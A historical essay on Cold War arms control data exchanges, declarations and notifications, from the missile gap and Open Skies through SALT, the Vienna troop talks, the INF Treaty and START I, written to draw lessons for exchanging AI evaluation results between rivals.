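# Data exchanges and notifications in arms control, and what they imply for sharing AI evaluations

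## What a data exchange is, and the guesswork it replaced, 1955–1961

In an arms control data exchange, each party tells the others what forces it has, on a set schedule and in an agreed format. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia sent each other an updated list of missiles, bombers and launchers every six months for more than a decade. A notification is a message about a single event, sent before the event or soon after it. In a 1988 agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' warning before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

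The first full declaration under a treaty is the baseline, against which the parties check later updates and inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of shorter-range missiles, came with lists of missiles and bases that served as a baseline. Inspectors spent the summer of 1988 comparing those lists with what was on the ground. The parties also need counting rules, which settle what counts as one item. The negotiators of New START, for example, agreed to count each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

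States have two main ways to check a declaration. One is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, such as an American satellite photographing a Russian submarine port. The other is on-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facility, where they might choose a missile and count the warheads on it.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network without human help. Companies and governments began to share some evaluation results in the 2020s, and rivals might one day exchange them as they once exchanged missile counts. The case for exchanging missile counts rests largely on what happened without such exchanges.

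### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that a "missile gap" was opening, in which the Soviet Union would have more long-range missiles than the United States and would have them sooner. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea. In February 1959 he said the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact.

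Western intelligence services had little evidence about Soviet missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the missile gap, says that foreigners could not visit most regions of the Soviet Union and that Western services had no agents with access to the missile programme for most of the 1950s. The U-2 spy plane photographed the test ranges, but it never covered most of the territory where operational missiles might be, and President Eisenhower grounded it for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

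In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies adopted a joint forecast of Soviet missile launchers, but the Air Force disagreed with its figures for the later years. CIA historians later compared both forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
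| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' estimates of the Soviet missile force for mid-1961 were too high by a factor of 35 to 50. They had little evidence beyond test flights, so they based the low end of the range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated that a force of the projected size would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. Air Force intelligence, however, concluded that the evidence existed and the collectors were missing it.

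By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree even on a range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an estimate published among the State Department's historical documents, set out three illustrative programmes, which would give the Soviet Union 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Army and Navy intelligence favoured the lowest, the Director of Central Intelligence the middle one and the Air Force the highest. All of them conceded that they had no direct evidence of the rate of production. The analysts had tried calculating how many missiles a Soviet planner would want in order to cripple American bomber bases, but the answer varied so much with the assumptions that they stopped using it as a guide.

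Satellite photographs settled the matter. In August 1960 a satellite of the CIA's Corona programme returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. One successful flight was still not enough. A single photograph could prove that a missile site existed, but to rule out a large force the analysts had to look everywhere it could be. In June 1961 the official estimate for that summer was still 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum of 6 September in the State Department's records called this "probably too high", and later that month the agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. The new estimate, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the true figure would be 91.

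Even after the photographs, the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers, though it had cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 700 to about 250. Secrecy had not misled the Americans about the Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. They had estimated that force at roughly 250 to 300 launchers, and the photographs gave them no reason to change the estimate.

### Planning for the worst

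Meanwhile the United States had been buying missiles. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Bird and Bird recount, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a digest of the Eisenhower administration's records, the president gave "the highest priority" for research and development to the main ones, including the land-based Atlas, Titan and Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, asked Congress to accelerate Polaris and expand Minuteman production capacity in March 1961, six months before the estimate was corrected. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines.

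Such orders come from worst-case planning, which means sizing one's own forces to the high end of what a rival might have. Suppose a planner knows only that the other side will have between 200 and 700 missiles. Preparing for too few could lose the country, while preparing for too many only wastes money, so the planner prepares for 700. The rival then sees a large new force being built, cannot be sure what it is for, and plans for the worst case too.

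In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief said he saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had built more ICBMs than its test programme required. He nevertheless thought it "prudent to assume", for planning purposes, that an operational force had existed since 1 January.

Moving away from the worst case was also politically risky, because without numbers to support them, officials who lowered the estimate looked as if they were wishing the threat away. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, he explained that analysts now asked what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson promptly held a hearing to find out why the standard had changed.

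Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later defended the practice in general terms. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he told a San Francisco audience that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" about a rival's capabilities and intentions.

An honest Soviet declaration would probably have prevented some of the American build-up, but the case is weaker than the table suggests, because ignorance was only one of the causes. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service with most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, and opposition politicians used leaked figures for their own purposes. Eisenhower, who knew no more than anyone else, refused crash programmes and worried that the missile race would bankrupt the country. The American force also kept growing after September 1961, when the gap had disappeared, partly because a count of today's launchers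 is a poor guide to next year's. The analysts who cut the current figure to between 10 and 25 still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred. Bird and Bird credit the correction with giving Washington its first rational basis for weapons procurement in over seven years, which is a more modest claim than saying that it stopped the race.

### Open Skies and the Soviet refusal

Eisenhower had proposed a remedy two years before the first Soviet ICBM flew. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), delivered at a summit on 21 July 1955, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and then let each other photograph them from the air. The plan became known as Open Skies. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*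 explained that the flights would verify the blueprints and pick up later changes. Like the later treaties, the plan combined a declaration with a means of checking it, but it limited nothing. Eisenhower told his advisers a week after making the offer that it did not include the designs of nuclear weapons.

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to study the idea, but Khrushchev rejected it at the buffet the same evening. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen, who took notes, recorded the reaction as "100 percent negative" (Bohlen, 1955, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*). Khrushchev objected that the exchange would merely confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence service already had, and would leave armaments where they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower turned to Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet wartime commander, and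 said that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would be reassuring. Both sides had a point, since a photograph showing that a base is not preparing an attack would also help an enemy bomb it.

The Soviet Union had its own plan, which would place inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airports to notice an army moving forward. Eisenhower thought it needed too many inspectors, but he told Khrushchev that he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his plan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's account that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out".

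The Soviet Union had a serious reason to refuse, because secrecy protects the weaker side. Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while the Americans knew very little about theirs, so an equal exchange would have brought unequal gains. By mid-1961, a truthful declaration would have listed four ICBM launchers, on sites with no hardening against attack, and shown American planners where to aim. It would also have ended Khrushchev's bluff about his missile force while the crisis over Berlin was growing. The Americans discovered the truth for themselves as that crisis neared its peak. Secrecy also encouraged the Americans to imagine a far larger force and to arm against it, but Soviet leaders may have judged that risk acceptable.

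The two sides tried again in November 1958, when experts from both blocs met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference, but they disagreed about its purpose. The Americans wanted to discuss methods of inspection and observation. According to Moscow radio reports translated by the CIA (1958), the Soviet delegation wanted to abolish foreign bases and reduce conventional forces. It refused even to discuss monitoring without arms limits, resisted inspection of Soviet military sites and declared long-range missiles off the agenda. The talks made some technical progress and then lapsed in January 1959.

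By then some of the Americans had come to accept part of the Soviet view. The chemist George Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he had grown steadily more alarmed at the scheme his own side was proposing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he argued that inspectors would learn how American striking forces were deployed and protected, and how ready they were. If the system then failed to give warning of an attack, the Soviets would have gained a great advantage for nothing. Faster weapons made warning harder. An army's days of preparation give a defender something to act on, but a ballistic missile leaves only minutes, and nobody knew how to monitor missile submarines. The president's science advisers raised the same worry in a memorandum that their chairman, Killian, sent to the State Department (*Letter From Killian to Herter*). They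 also feared that a false alarm could raise the tensions the monitoring system was supposed to lower.

Kistiakowsky and his colleagues concluded that inspection made sense only together with limits on arms. If the parties agreed to hold their forces to a fixed level, inspectors would have ample time to check whether they had, and nobody's survival would depend on a split-second warning. The Soviets had been making a similar argument, although they wanted the reductions to include America's foreign bases.

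Kistiakowsky also came home from Geneva believing that the Soviet Union now had an operational force of long-range missiles, because the Soviet delegates attached such importance to these missiles and would not talk about them. Their silence had in fact protected a weakness, since the force had only four launchers in mid-1960, well over a year later.

Does telling a rival the truth calm a competition, even when it shows that one side is behind? Would it do the same for AI, where rivals would disclose test results instead of the number of launchers they have?

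## Negotiating with one side's numbers, 1969–1986

When the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969, American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for nine years. The Americans had a good count of Soviet launchers, but the Soviet Union still declared no figures of its own. The delegates therefore negotiated using American figures for both arsenals, which were sufficient for most of a decade.

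According to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*, Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, began by detailing his own country's arsenal, which included 1,054 ICBMs, and stressed that its purpose was retaliation. The Soviet side did not describe its own forces in return. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told a 1994 reunion of former officials that his side had never volunteered a figure for its nuclear arms. It waited for the Americans to offer one, said yes or no, and sometimes added or subtracted a little. "All the numbers were American," he recalled, in the transcript prepared by Savranskaya and Welch (1994), *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. He was exaggerating, since Moscow did declare its own figures in 1979, but only after ten years of talks.

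Even some of the Soviet negotiators did not know the figures. At one early session the head of their delegation, Vladimir Semenov, could not remember whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was much larger, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, broke in to correct him. According to the political scientist Graham Allison in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (1974), Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet weapons, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

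Allison did not attend the talks, but people who did remembered the same ignorance. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, said that Semenov avoided exploratory talks with Smith and sent two aides to meet Garthoff instead, partly because Semenov lacked the expertise. According to a transcript held by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin told the 1994 meeting that Soviet diplomats did not even know the names of their own weapons and used the American ones. In his telegrams to Moscow he called a new Soviet bomber the "Backfire", its Western name, and the only picture of it he ever saw was in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to let the negotiators visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, but this was impossible because the bombers were top secret. If a Soviet general said that one missile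 was worth five of another, Dobrynin had no way to dispute it.

A Soviet diplomat's agreement was weak evidence that an American number was right, because he had often learned the number from the Americans. The Soviet officers knew the real numbers, but at least one of them wanted the subject dropped.

SALT I, which the two governments signed in May 1972, avoided the problem with a freeze. Paul Warnke, who later led the American side in SALT II, told the journalist Walter Pincus in 1979 that the interim agreement on offensive arms held ballistic missile launchers at the number already built or under construction. Missile silos take a long time to dig and can't be moved, so each government could watch for new ones by satellite without needing an official total from the other. But the agreement did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Warnke estimated that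 the United States alone then added about three warheads a day.

### The SALT II data base

SALT II was to hold both sides to the same ceiling, so the negotiators needed an agreed starting count. On 18 June 1979 in Vienna, the two chief delegates signed a memorandum giving the numbers in ten categories as of 1 November 1978. Each government also declared its own forces as of the day of signing. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces all three documents.

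| Category | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Submarine missile launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

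MIRVs are multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. A seventh category, fixed ICBM launchers, had the same count as all ICBM launchers on each side, because neither side declared any mobile ones. The last three categories covered ballistic missiles fired from aircraft, and both sides declared none.

Launchers and bombers together came to 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. Under the treaty's eventual ceiling of 2,250, the Americans would have to give up 33 and the Soviets 254. The table also shows that counts go out of date quickly. In seven and a half months, the Soviet Union added 48 launchers with MIRVs while its total number of launchers stayed the same.

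This broke with Soviet tradition. Soviet diplomats had negotiated for years without figures of their own, and now the head of their delegation was signing a list of Soviet forces and handing it to the Americans. Warnke named the exchange of strategic data among the demands that Moscow had conceded between 1972 and 1978. The content was less remarkable, since the memorandum gave no locations, missile types or warhead numbers. The launcher totals probably told American intelligence little that it had not already learned from satellites, but they gave the two governments an agreed baseline.

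The Backfire was not in the table because the treaty did not count it as a heavy bomber. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev addressed it in a written statement that he handed to President Carter two days before the signing. He confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year, and Carter replied that the United States regarded this commitment as essential to the treaty.

The treaty, reproduced in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), also required the parties to update the data base at regular sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that dealt with compliance. This would have been a standing data exchange, but the treaty never entered into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments then said they would respect the unratified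 treaty. In May 1986, President Reagan, who had accused Moscow of violating it, announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT limits.

### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) dealt with soldiers, who are harder to count from orbit than missile silos. NATO proposed the talks in 1968, and they opened in Vienna in 1973. They covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same level, so the larger army would have to cut more. The Soviet delegation denied that its side was larger. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, the delegation even objected to the word "balanced" in the title of the talks and suggested a longer name without it.

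At first NATO supplied the figures for both alliances here too. In a working paper, NATO (1975) compiled data on the two armies entirely from its own documents, and NATO (1977) set out counting rules that, for example, left out paramilitary forces. The estimates kept changing. In a joint memorandum with military intelligence, the CIA (1974) raised its figure for Warsaw Pact tanks in the area from 15,500 to 16,000 and planned to revise it every three months. In a later briefing, the CIA (1976) gave a figure of 18,400, though the earlier figure covered only medium and heavy tanks in active units.

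In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact presented its own figures, declaring about 805,000 ground troops in the area. In its briefing that August, the CIA estimated that the Pact had 950,000 and NATO 790,000. The Pact's army was 20 per cent larger than NATO's by the American count but almost equal to it by the Pact's.

The gap of roughly 145,000 men blocked agreement because the size of the Pact's withdrawal depended on whose count was used. NATO proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance, and in 1978 the Pact accepted that number in principle. To reach it, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 men by its own count or 250,000 by the American one. NATO would have to withdraw about 90,000 either way. If the parties had used the Pact's figure and the Americans were right, the Pact could have withdrawn 105,000 men, announced that it had reached the ceiling and still had 845,000 in place.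 If they had used the American figure and the Pact was telling the truth, withdrawing 250,000 men would have left it with 555,000.

The negotiators never established what caused the gap. The Pact may have left out men NATO counted, NATO may have overestimated the number of men in Pact units, or the declaration may have been false. To find out, the two sides would have had to compare their lists unit by unit, but the Pact would provide only broad subtotals.

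Counting rules alone could have produced a difference of that size. In January 1989 the Pact published its fullest account yet of its forces, this time for all of Europe. It claimed near equality in manpower, with 3.6 million troops to NATO's 3.7 million. NATO's own figures were 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* attributed the disagreement mainly to the navy and air force personnel whom the Pact included and NATO did not. In the same newspaper's *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*, an American official complained that the Pact had also counted American forces with missions outside Europe.

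In 1989 the Warsaw Pact reported about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO had estimated, so it was not simply hiding its strength. It also counted 30,690 NATO tanks, while NATO counted 16,424. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which printed the two counts side by side, called the discrepancy a major obstacle to the next round of talks on conventional forces.

In December 1985 NATO offered to set the data dispute aside and accept a small first withdrawal without agreed figures if the Pact allowed up to thirty inspections a year. The Pact refused inspection on that scale, and the MBFR talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. Moscow's resistance to unequal cuts was also an obstacle. Moscow had taken that position before it declared any figures, and a figure close to parity suited it.

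Even so, the Warsaw Pact's 1976 declaration of its troop numbers probably made agreement harder. Until then the two sides had disagreed about the balance in general terms. Afterwards NATO could not accept the Pact's figure without rejecting its own intelligence, and the Pact could not correct the figure without admitting that it had made a mistake or lied. The SALT II figures caused no such dispute, because the Americans could count silos and submarines themselves. A declaration that a rival cannot check may become one more thing to argue about. Checking troop numbers required on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union first accepted on a large scale in the 1987 INF Treaty, for its missiles.

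### Warnings about single events

Notifications required far less disclosure than a count of forces, and the two governments agreed on them sooner. They signed the first agreement, drafted by a working group set up during SALT, on 30 September 1971. Its text appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to report immediately any unidentified objects its warning systems detected, and any interference with those systems, if these could lead to war. Urgent messages were to go over the hot line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

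The 1971 agreement also required advance notice of missile launches, but only if the missile would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. A Soviet test from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, thousands of kilometres away, needed no notice because both places were inside the Soviet Union. The two governments did not close this gap for long-range missiles until 1988.

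Most of these duties applied only if something went badly wrong, so they gave the parties little practice. The hot line, however, was useful for other purposes. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that the two governments first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, and that President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election by hacking.

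The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 addressed frequent dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. For nearly a decade, Pedrozo (2012) writes, Soviet aircraft and ships had buzzed American vessels, bumped them and staged mock attacks on them. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet ships collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier's flight operations. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union agreed in 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that they finished so quickly because the discussion was practical and the navies kept it away from political attention.

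Under the agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides would exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement was working. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol in which they also promised not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships. In 1975, the Helsinki Final Act extended advance notice to large army exercises.

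Bogart concludes that the agreement lessened tension, but the book reviewed in Bogart's *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. Pedrozo is therefore too generous in crediting the agreement with all but eliminating unsafe conduct between the two navies for forty years. The agreement did have a practical advantage over the troop declarations in Vienna, because the crews on both sides saw each incident for themselves, and neither navy had to reveal the size of its fleet to complain about a near miss.

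The annual reviews also survived the crisis that stopped SALT II. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials considered postponing the 1980 meeting or moving it to a neutral city. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), legal adviser M. J. Cifrino objected that the Soviets could call this a breach, and that the United States could use the review to seek redress for Soviet violations. Cifrino won the argument, and two weeks later an American delegation was in Moscow with a list of incidents to discuss.

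## The first full nuclear declarations: the INF Treaty and START I, 1987–2009

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, ten months after NATO proposed troop inspections at the Vienna talks, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive on-site inspection of missiles. By July 1987, it had also agreed in principle to exchange data and to let American observers watch it destroy missiles, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021).

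The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* says the treaty gave them three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban made disclosure less dangerous than under Open Skies because, although a list of missile bases shows an enemy where to aim, every missile on this list would soon be destroyed. The treaty also combined inspection with limits on arms, as Kistiakowsky had recommended.

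### The INF lists and the first inspections

Each side declared its forces as of 1 November 1987 in a memorandum attached to the INF Treaty. The totals below come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*.

| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, deployed | 429 | 470 |
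| Intermediate-range missiles, not deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Shorter-range missiles, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range missiles, not deployed | 178 | 539 |
| All missiles | 867 | 1,752 |
| All launchers | 283 | 845 |

The SALT II data base had contained only totals, but the INF memorandum gave figures for each base. At Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, the Soviet Union declared six launchers and six SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each. It gave the base's position to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, or within about 30 metres. Each side also handed over a diagram of every base, and photographs and measurements of each type of missile and launcher. An SS-20 was 16.49 metres long, for example, and its launcher weighed 40.25 tonnes. The inspection rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors weigh and measure the missiles and launchers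 for themselves.

American inspectors carried out their first inspection at Rechitsa on 1 July 1988, the same day that fifty Soviet inspectors landed at an air force base in California. According to International Information Programs, a US government information service, the parties had 90 days to inspect every declared facility, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union. By the time inspections ended in 2001, American teams had carried out 851 inspections, and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states had carried out 540.

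American analysts probably learned more from the memorandum about missiles in storage than about anything else. Satellite images could show missile bases and launcher movements, but not how many missiles were inside a warehouse. Just over half of the Soviet missiles on the list were not deployed, including 170 at one depot, Bronnaya Gora, and 144 SS-20s at another, Kolosovo. Earlier American estimates of those stocks had to rely on indirect evidence, such as how many missiles a factory could produce.

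The number of missiles destroyed was close to the number declared. The Soviet Union had listed 650 SS-20s, and the American official history *On-Site Inspections INF Treaty* (1993) reports that it destroyed the last of 654 in May 1991. According to the Atomic Archive website's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles in all, 94 more than the total in the table. Most of the difference consists of 84 cruise missiles of a type it had never deployed, which the memorandum listed separately. The United States eliminated 846, which was 21 fewer than it had declared. Small differences are unsurprising because the lists were seven months old when the treaty entered into force. But the close match is weak evidence of honesty, because a state that had hidden missiles would also have destroyed only the ones on its list.

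### The SS-23s that were not on the list

In October 1989 the Soviet Union declared that it had met its obligation to destroy its SS-23 missiles, which had a range of about 300 miles. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. American officials asked about them and learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had also received the missile. Hyde (1990), a Republican critic of the administration's verification policies, told Congress in *The SS-23 Issue* that the affair illustrated problems "endemic to future arms control".

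The Soviet Union argued that it had transferred the missiles before it signed the treaty, to countries that were not parties to it. The American government replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because it was supposed to declare and destroy all SS-23s. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) sets out both positions.

The Soviet argument was legally defensible, since the memorandum covered only the two parties' missiles. It listed 53 Soviet SS-23s at two bases in East Germany and none belonging to the East German army. But a declaration can mislead even when every line is correct. The Americans had been negotiating to remove a class of missile from Europe, and the Soviet negotiators knew that some of those missiles would stay.

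The inspections could not have exposed this, because the baseline teams went only to declared facilities. They could confirm that a base held six missiles but could not rule out another base in a different country. The Americans learned of the transfers only because East Germany announced that it had the missiles. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia still had theirs, and the United States was offering to help destroy them.

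### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Treaties that required hundreds of messages a year needed a channel to carry them. In 1983 a working group started by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine. That autumn the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow into raising its own readiness. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that these scares helped advance the proposal. The final agreement, of 15 September 1987, was narrower, with the centres transmitting notifications but not managing crises. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for this, but CIA reports from the talks show that the Soviet delegation had insisted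 on a strictly nuclear role.

The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. The State Department's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* prints the agreement, which specifies identical fax machines at both ends, linked by one Western and one Soviet satellite circuit at 4,800 bits per second. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian. Security devices scrambled each message with random data from floppy disks, and each government delivered keys to the other through its embassy. Messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise. Either side could also send a message that no treaty required, as a gesture of goodwill.

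The centres opened on 1 April 1988, and the American one exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two later events to show why such a channel matters. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists gave the Russian Foreign Ministry advance notice of a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the warning system. The officers took the rocket for a possible attack, and President Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. A State Department official used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia.

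Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the Russian centre would have passed the Norwegian notice to the right people. This is plausible because the centre was in the ministry that needed the warning. But their view calls for caution, because Gottemoeller had been the State Department's senior official for arms control verification and two episodes are weak evidence. They also acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres are the reason no accidental escalation has occurred.

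### Twenty-four hours' notice of a launch

The agreement on missile launches came out of the START negotiations on long-range weapons. Both sides had already drafted similar rules for that treaty, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), and in mid-May 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz suggested turning them into a separate agreement. A White House fact sheet kept by the Reagan Library (1988) records that the Soviets accepted on a Sunday. The ministers signed the agreement two days later, on 31 May.

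The agreement covers every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, including tests that stay inside the launching country's own territory. The launching country notifies the other through the centres at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The notice stays valid for four days, and neither a delay within that time nor a cancellation requires a second one. For submarine launches, the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) is deliberately vague about location. The notice need only name a sea or bay, or one quarter of an ocean, so the other side learns that the launch is a test without learning exactly where the submarine is.

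The rule did not require either side to reveal how many missiles it had, and it has outlasted the treaties that required them to do so. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia still observe the rule.

### START I, from the first list to the daily messages

The two presidents signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Unlike the INF Treaty, it left most of the declared weapons in service, so the negotiators faced the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to attack. The treaty was in force from 1994 to 2009, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all took part after the Soviet Union broke up.

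Before signing START I, each side gave the other a full declaration of its forces as of 1 September 1990. The American government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, explains that the two sides chose this date to leave time to study each other's figures. The declaration gave the number of missiles, launchers and bombers of each type at each base, along with factories, storage sites, test ranges and technical measurements. Some of the figures were unfavourable to the side that declared them. The Soviet Union, for example, listed 37 fixed test launchers although the treaty would allow only 25, so it had to destroy 12.

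The negotiators also avoided a deadlock over figures like the one that had blocked the Vienna troop talks. Under START, either side could accept the other's list as a starting point and challenge an entry later. Receiving a figure meant agreeing to it only for a few items, such as the number of warheads each existing type of missile would be counted as carrying.

Site diagrams and photographs followed, under detailed rules. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required sharp black-and-white photographs in which the weapon filled at least 80 per cent of the frame and stood beside a measuring rod marked in half-metres. Diagrams had to show the buildings large enough to hold a declared weapon. The system excluded shipyards because the Americans judged that they could not protect sensitive technology there during an inspection. The parties instead listed submarines under repair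 at their home bases and relied on satellites to watch them.

Each side updated the data every six months, and had 30 days after the end of each period to send the new list. Between updates it sent notifications, in ten families. These covered:

- changes in the data
- movements of weapons
- the weight a missile could carry, called its throw-weight
- conversion and destruction of weapons
- displays of weapons to help the other side's satellites
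- flight tests
- new types of weapon
- corrections to earlier notices
- inspections
- the scattering of forces in a crisis

The receiving centre had one hour to acknowledge each message. The table gives some of the deadlines in the State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*.

| Event | When the other side had to know |
|---|---|
| Any change in the declared data | Within 5 days |
| Digging starts on a new missile silo | Within 5 days |
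| A new factory is to produce missiles | At least 90 days before the first one leaves |
| A missile that is not deployed moves to another site | Within 48 hours after the move |
| A mobile missile leaves for a new base | At least 24 hours before, and again within 48 hours after arrival |
| A bomber visits another base for more than a day | Within 8 hours after the first 24 |
| Mobile missiles scatter in an exercise | Within 18 hours after the start |
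| Planned forces at the end of the year | By 1 February |

The last row covers future forces, since a count of current forces reveals little about them. Each side announced its plans for the current year, including how many of each type it meant to deploy or destroy. It also had to give at least 30 days' warning if it would end the year with more of any type than planned.

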